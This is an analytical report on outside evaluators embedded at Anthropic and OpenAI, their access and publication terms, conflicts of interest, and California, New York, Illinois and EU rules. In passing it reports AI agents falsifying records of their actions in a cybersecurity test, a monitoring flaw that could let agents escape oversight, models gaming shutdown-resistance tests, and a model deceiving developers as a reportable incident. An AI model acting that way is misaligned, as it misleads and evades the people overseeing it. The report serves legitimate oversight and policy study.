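The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September 2026 sets out minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The five conditions are:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes any reward depend on their findings.
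2. **Differing views.** Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for narrow reasons such as privacy and security. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't sue over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
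5. **Access.** Evaluators get what senior employees doing comparable work get, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable, and cite AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for credible evaluations, as an example. Early adopters include METR, in its Frontier Risk Report, and the evaluation groups Transluce and SecureBio. According to its *Careers* page, METR also contributed to the standard. Evaluators are therefore writing rules for their own work, much as developers do in the Frontier Model Forum. Some signatories would also gain work if companies had to admit several organisations, though they would take on new duties.

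The five conditions cover editing, access and punishment thoroughly, but they let the company choose its evaluators. They also let the company pay them, as long as the money doesn't depend on the findings. Experts raised the problem of selection with Reuters, whose report CNA published as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A company could meet all five conditions and still pick the evaluators whose assumptions it likes best.

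### METR and Accenture

Anthropic works with two evaluators whose ties to the company raise different problems. METR has many professional ties to Anthropic but no commercial ones. Accenture, a consulting firm, has large commercial ties.

| Condition in the letter | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs it | Meets it | Meets it |
| No other significant business with the developer | Meets it, but uses free access to models | Fails, because the two companies run a joint business group |
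| No reward that depends on findings | Takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic pays directly; no public evidence that the fee depends on findings |
| Full editorial control | Mostly: Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Not yet: Anthropic gives it more limited publication rights |
| Funding that survives a harsh report | Donations, which Anthropic cannot withdraw | Anthropic could end the contract |
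| Access equal to senior staff | Nearly, but without model architecture or legally privileged material | More limited so far |

Critics of METR focus on its personal ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. El Destape notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of its main funders also have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a partisan outlet, adds that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Dario Amodei. Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, is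 married to Holden Karnofsky.

Having once been housemates is weak evidence of bias, but the tie to Karnofsky deserves more attention because he developed the idea of frontier safety policies with METR before he joined Anthropic. METR now reviews risk reports written under a kind of policy it helped invent, whereas a financial auditor would try to avoid checking its own earlier work.

METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its founder, Beth Barnes, admitted in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that METR would accept some donations from individual employees of AI companies, though it has since ruled out donations from employees of frontier developers. Her other example was free access to models, which METR still receives and which is worth a lot of money, as the bill for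 the Hugging Face investigation showed. METR's donors have pledged around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive the loss of one company's credits, but it can't buy access to unreleased models.

The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Being too close to Anthropic would make METR's reports too gentle, while having donors who want alarming news would make them too harsh. METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 don't clearly fit either account, because METR accepted Anthropic's reassuring conclusions but criticised the evidence for them. METR could still be biased in subtler ways, such as by sharing Anthropic's view of which dangers deserve study.

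Some overlap may also be necessary for expertise. Barnes writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training. An evaluator with no former insiders might be more independent but miss the flaws in those arguments.

Editorial control has been a more concrete problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR did the work unpaid and approved the final text. Anthropic announced stronger terms in October.

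Accenture has a financial conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. A damaging report on Claude from Faculty would hurt a product that its parent company sells. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it sold consulting to Enron while auditing its accounts.

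Anthropic justifies the payment by citing the urgency of the work, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. One argument for using a large firm such as Accenture is that it could supply many more people than METR's team of six. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

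Accenture is also too big to depend on this contract. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% a year. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Faculty is a much smaller business, and its managers may care a great deal about keeping Anthropic as a client.

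None of this is evidence that Faculty's staff have softened a finding, but it means outsiders should give less weight to a reassuring report from Faculty than to the same report from an evaluator with no stake in selling Claude. A critical report would deserve more weight than usual, because Accenture would be acting against its own interests.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Power it takes from the company | What it leaves unsolved |
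|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment | The company can still choose a lenient evaluator |
| Assignment by a public body | Selection | Few evaluators to assign; political pressure |
| Licensing | Part of selection | A licensed evaluator may still want to please its client |
| Cooling-off periods | The chance to reward staff with jobs | Fewer experts available |

**Pooled funding** is the easiest option to start because companies can do it without a new law. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. A single company could then no longer cut off an evaluator's funding for criticising it. But the Forum's members would all prefer lenient evaluators, so someone outside the Forum would have to decide who gets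 the money. The Gujarat researchers expected central payment to achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors.

**Assignment by a public body** deals with that problem. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners. A public body could start by letting the company choose its evaluator and assigning a second one to re-check a few of the first one's conclusions. This would require fewer qualified organisations than assigning every evaluator, and the company's chosen evaluator would know that someone else might repeat its work.

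Governments also have preferences that could bias their choice of evaluators. An official who shared Sacks's view of METR could leave METR off the list of evaluators, and a government that wanted fast AI development could favour lenient ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Publishing the criteria for assigning evaluators would help, as would requiring the public body to give reasons when it excludes one.

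Licensing alone has a poor record. Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could serve a plant, but they still filed false reports. American financial auditing did better by combining registration with inspections and fines. A licence for AI evaluators would therefore be useful mainly if the licensing body also re-checked their work.

**Cooling-off periods** limit how quickly people can move between a company and its evaluator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI could bar evaluators from reviewing a former employer for two years while letting them review its competitors. It could also stop METR staff who evaluate Anthropic from taking jobs there straight afterwards, because the hope of being hired can bias an evaluator as much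 as a fee. A ban on all former insiders would go too far, since it would exclude many of the people who understand how these companies train their models.

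## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them roughly the same access as an employee. This was the only part of his plan for pacing AI development that Anthropic could carry out alone. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the promise than any of OpenAI's.

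### What employee-level access was supposed to mean

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the pledge, describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and notice problems its own staff had missed.

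Outsiders had much weaker rights a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its contracts for testing models before release. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI treated the contract terms and whatever testers learned from an unreleased model as confidential. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and promised that no payment depended on the results.

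On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the areas include whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, which tests of a finished model can't show. OpenAI also wanted assessors to check whether its training methods reward deception, and to attack its safeguards with gray-box access. It expected to divide the work among several organisations by expertise. A company would get time to fix any problems before publication and could request redactions.

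This plan already differed from the one Altman had announced. A new engineer who reads an old incident report or hears a complaint over lunch may discover a problem nobody had asked about, which an assessor with one defined question is less likely to find.

### Bargaining over publication

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on contracts. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect their trade secrets. NDTV, which carried a Reuters report on the talks, explains that the information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, an evaluator checking whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people has to study the training method, which competitors would also want to see. The companies also worried that evaluators might pass information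 to rivals.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI tried out one arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its internal monitoring. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it gave them stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents escape monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

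OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from this summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, because its staff learned about the flaws and worked on them. But a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a minor technical detail or the most worrying finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

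On 14 October, METR published proposals for how to do such work. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its proposal for assessing alignment set out a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who works on such questions, including the company's training code and simulation software. With this access, an evaluator could run its own experiments, such as changing what a model is rewarded for and checking whether it still learns to deceive. The evaluator couldn't learn this from the company's records if the company had never run the experiment.

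### METR and the tiers below it at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

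The evaluators still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though Clubic adds that Anthropic generally aims to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when a question requires it. The company is cautious because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as METR does. The six are therefore bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

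METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up its veto and can only require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as accepting that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether they were justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

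METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of the previous edition of Anthropic's risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. METR did not review those sections of the February report, so SecureBio's work fills part of that gap. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

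The terms of Anthropic's first tier do not meet its own criteria. It wrote that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish, and SecureBio does not yet have that freedom. Caution is reasonable because a careless sentence about a pathogen could help an attacker, but Anthropic could deal with that risk if it only had the power to redact dangerous details. Its power to approve the whole review also lets it hold back an embarrassing conclusion. SecureBio also knows that Anthropic will decide on its promotion after reading its current work.

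Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is at an early stage. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic make it a less independent evaluator. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four partners

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators, each with its own task. OpenAI chose to start with alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use.

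Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess the four claims about subversion. It plans one report on whether training rewards subversion and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect the relevant reasoning. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an essential part of the deal is that OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

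OpenAI plans to have METR carry out two assessments. In the first, METR would search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities, query checkpoints and examine records of training, tests and monitoring. The second assessment, on which OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement, would test OpenAI's monitors again. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. For example, METR would need further permission to trace a behaviour back to an earlier run.

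Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The review is useful because OpenAI relies on those tests in its system cards. If the tests miss certain kinds of deception, a low rate in a system card is weak evidence that deception is rare.

Goodfire's role least resembles an independent assessment. Its researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't serve as an outside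 check on the company.

### The terms compared

The table covers the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. The terms come from Anthropic's announcement and press reports about it, Apollo's statements as quoted by Zvi and UA.News, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
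| Staff | Six | Six | No number announced |
| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data and rewards; monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents |
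| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; other items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Conversations with employees | Staff can share information as with a colleague | Only with staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Only with researchers OpenAI has approved |
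| Approval of evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each team member |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
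| Right to describe restrictions | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and unanswered questions limit its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and whether this affected its conclusions |
| Appeal | No formal route announced; METR can object publicly | OpenAI's dispute process for the pilots | OpenAI executives, then the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

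The biggest difference is that METR can look at most things inside Anthropic unless they fall into a closed category, while Apollo and Transluce can look only at what OpenAI has opened for them. This matters a great deal for dangers nobody has thought of, because Transluce can't request a document it doesn't know exists. It matters little if an evaluator already knows which records it needs.

OpenAI's terms are better in one respect. Transluce can take a dispute to a committee with authority over the company, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. METR can complain in public about a redaction at Anthropic, but its readers can't see the hidden text, so they can't judge who is right.

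### One bad finding, two contracts

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hid its mistakes from users in 60 of 1,000 coding tasks, and that the company's own tests missed this. The company uses the model internally but has not released it.

If METR found that an unreleased Anthropic model had concealed mistakes and that Anthropic had failed to notice, it could publish the finding without permission. Anthropic would read the draft and might require METR to remove details of the model's training, though METR could say that it considered the redaction unjustified. The public would still learn about the concealment and Anthropic's failure to notice it, and probably how often it happened. But readers might never learn why the model behaved this way, which other developers would need to know to avoid the problem.

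METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November, followed this pattern, with published conclusions and heavily redacted evidence. Before the October terms, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also dismissed Anthropic's staff survey as weak evidence, partly because METR's earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. So far, Anthropic has let METR publish unwelcome judgements, though none has been as damaging as proof of a serious danger would be.

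At OpenAI, Transluce would give the company its draft in advance, and OpenAI could request the removal of non-public information. But the finding could not appear in the public report, because the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the full version and could ask OpenAI's executives what they planned to do. The public would know only that this restriction existed, and perhaps that it had affected Transluce's conclusions, so readers couldn't tell whether Transluce had found something alarming about an internal model or nothing at all.

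If OpenAI had already released the model, the public would learn much more. Transluce has editorial control over its report and could publish the failure rate and the weakness in OpenAI's tests, apart from any redactions. It might also partly get around the bar by using a released model. If the same test missed the same behaviour in that model, Transluce could show that the test was unreliable, and readers could then suspect a similar problem in the internal models.

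The ban on disclosure keeps a central part of the 2025 contracts, which made everything testers learned from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since competitors can learn a lot about a future product from its test results. But the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the dangers of using models internally. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, and a rule like Transluce's would have prevented evaluators from warning the public about that model until after the attack.

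Further rules limit what an evaluator can publish from what employees tell it. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from logs. This protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

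### Objections to the pilots

OpenAI's first phase falls short of Altman's pledge, since Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Zvi agrees that OpenAI has not met the commitment, but he is glad that it chose credible partners for valuable work without being forced to. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

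In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises how narrow the evaluators' access is. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

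Von Arx also points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which NPR calls a glaring omission. These messages can show what staff were worried about before anyone had prepared an answer for an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale on which auditors need relevant internal messages only at AAL-3 and above, so a lower-level assessment can do without them. But such an assessment can't rule out that staff discussed a problem and left it out of the official records.

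The most specific complaint has been about Apollo's rules for interviews. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't report a problem confidentially this way. The open letter on embedded evaluators and METR's October proposal had both called for private conversations with staff.

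OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes this rule more worrying. The researchers and the company disagree about what happened, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. But employees may become more cautious either way. Someone who is unsure whether the three lost their jobs for raising concerns has a reason not to raise any, especially if managers will know about the conversation.

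Even a moderate drop in employees' willingness to talk to evaluators can have a large effect. Suppose five employees know about a problem, and each independently has a 40% chance of telling an evaluator in confidence. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If the need to involve the company reduces each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the problem falls to about 23%. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence one another, which could make silence even more likely.

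Anthropic's arrangement has also drawn criticism from Jacob Krell, who considers METR's team far too small. In Global Security Mag, he compares it to security audits he has seen, in which two auditors found real problems in the areas they had time to reach and left the rest unexamined. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, hoped the practice would become standard across the industry.

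Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they can check far more than earlier evaluators could. If Apollo's six work full time at OpenAI for four months, they will put in about 520 working days. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a combined 18 working days on site. Evaluators' reports need to identify the areas they didn't examine. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work at Anthropic, which should help readers avoid judging the whole company from a sample.

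Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what its assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) The different terms will make the results harder to combine. If Apollo reports no subversion in the models it examined and Transluce finds gaps in the tests it reviewed, readers will need to know whether their work covered the same models.

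Apollo wants more access than it received. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access, including to all relevant data, logs and documents, necessary for a truly independent assessment, even if a developer tries to hide unfavourable information. As an example of how such records could help, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, says that a model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it for that test, and only the training data could reveal this.

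### How the companies reply

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and help establish good practice. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, adding that nobody had settled how to fund the work. Both are right that no formal standards exist, and this excuses some awkward terms in a first contract. It is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's narrow scope, because METR had published a detailed proposal a month earlier, which OpenAI cited in a footnote. Transluce will also use AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, to document the conditions it works under.

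Both companies rightly argue that they have to protect secrets. METR now has people working on Anthropic's models and plans to work on OpenAI's largest training run, so a careless remark could pass valuable information between two major competitors. Evaluators would also become attractive targets for spies. But Anthropic faces the same risks and handles them mostly by withholding specific categories of information and separating the METR team from its colleagues. This suggests OpenAI could give evaluators more access without giving up its secrets, though Anthropic's arrangement is too new to have been proven secure.

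OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to interview employees who aren't yet approved, and can seek a formal statement about things they learn informally. This helps assessors who already know whom to ask, but it doesn't help employees who want to stay anonymous.

The best argument for patience is that these are pilots. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalised the details. The next contract will be a good test of OpenAI's intentions, because inexperience will no longer be a convincing explanation if OpenAI still bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models.

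### Reports so far, and the other developers

By early December 2026, the two main public reports from this kind of access were the short summary of the summer exercise at OpenAI and METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic. METR's access for the Anthropic assessment began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. NPR credits that assessment with prompting concern about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI, and notes that some people have called for new regulation in response.

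OpenAI's November pilots have not had time to produce comparable results. Transluce's six weeks run until at least mid-January 2027. Apollo gave no start date, but its four months would run until mid-March even if they had begun on the day of the announcement.

No evaluators are publicly known to be embedded at Google, Meta or xAI. All three signed the White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, but that is a much looser commitment than embedding outside evaluators.

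Google and Meta have at least taken part in METR's assessment of rogue deployments. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Because the companies could approve what non-public information METR disclosed, they had more control over publication than Anthropic now has over METR's work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* does not list xAI among the four participating companies, although Elon Musk later endorsed the essay in which Amodei proposed embedded evaluators.

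## Laws and official agreements that build on company policies

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers, including Google and Meta, to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for the same companies. Google and Meta can still refuse to let evaluators work in their offices.

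California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, leaves each company to write its own safety policy but legally requires the company to follow whatever it publishes. A company that breaks its published commitments can now be fined, whereas before it risked only some embarrassment. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

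GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text of the law, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of third parties and the risks of internal use. The state doesn't choose the thresholds, and a company can satisfy the clause on third parties by describing a very small role for them.

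The law requires a policy to cover catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a policy limited to disasters of that size would miss many that the law includes.

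### From a promise to a penalty

Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue includes the invented promise about 200 laboratory questions in the policy it publishes under SB 53. Under that promise, if a model answers 120 or more correctly, the company won't release it until an outside tester has attacked its safeguards for 300 hours. The company's next model answers 130 correctly. The company releases it after only 40 hours of outside testing and states in the system card that it followed its policy.

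The company has broken the law by failing to comply with its own policy. It has also broken the law by making a false statement about its compliance, unless that statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may have committed a third violation if the system card doesn't summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, which the law requires for each new model. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. If a court found all three and counted each once, the company would pay at most $3 million.

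Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and he would first have to learn about the 40 hours. The tester might tell him, if its contract allows. An employee who manages the relevant risks could also tell him, because SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to stop such employees from reporting violations and from punishing those who do.

The penalty may still be too small to change the decision. If the remaining 260 hours of testing would have delayed the release by two weeks and cost the company $20 million, breaking the promise would be cheaper even if California were certain to fine it. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for this company. If the same conduct also broke EU law and drew the maximum fine, the expected fine would exceed $20 million as long as the chance of punishment was above 1 in 15. A lawsuit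 could also drive away customers and expose internal documents, so the fine isn't the only deterrent in California.

If the company had promised only "appropriate measures, which may include delaying its release", the attorney general would have had almost no case. SB 53 also doesn't forbid a company to weaken its policy, though the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026.

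### Which incidents a company must report

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
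- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 probably don't qualify. Nobody was hurt when a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts seems to have misunderstood an instruction. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions during a cybersecurity test, and the test wasn't designed to provoke deception, so the state could argue that this falls under the fourth kind. OpenAI could answer that the falsifications investigators found were small experiments that didn't make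 a catastrophe materially more likely.

Even a reportable incident may not become public, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's yearly report, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. SB 53 also does not require anyone to warn an organisation attacked by a model, so Australia's government could still have waited three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its health statistics portal.

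Large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, and the fuller public report is due only when a company makes a new model available to others. Officials now have some information about unreleased models, but it comes from companies' summaries of their own assessments.

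### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
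| Published | Safety policy; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit reports | Summaries of the policy and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Goes only to officials | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | Same | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Full policy and model reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
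| Outside assessment | Company describes its use of third parties | Same | Independent audit every year | Independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
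| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; policy and audit duties on 1 January 2028 | Duties on 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the text, repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle them. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original act would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers therefore cut the maximum by 90%.

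New York is stricter than California on timing. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers will share the cost. The office can add rules, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation. Developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts to operate a frontier model in New York, and can be fined $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

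Illinois made the biggest addition. It is the first state to require an independent third party to audit large developers' compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also covers auditors' access and the publication of results (official summary on LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

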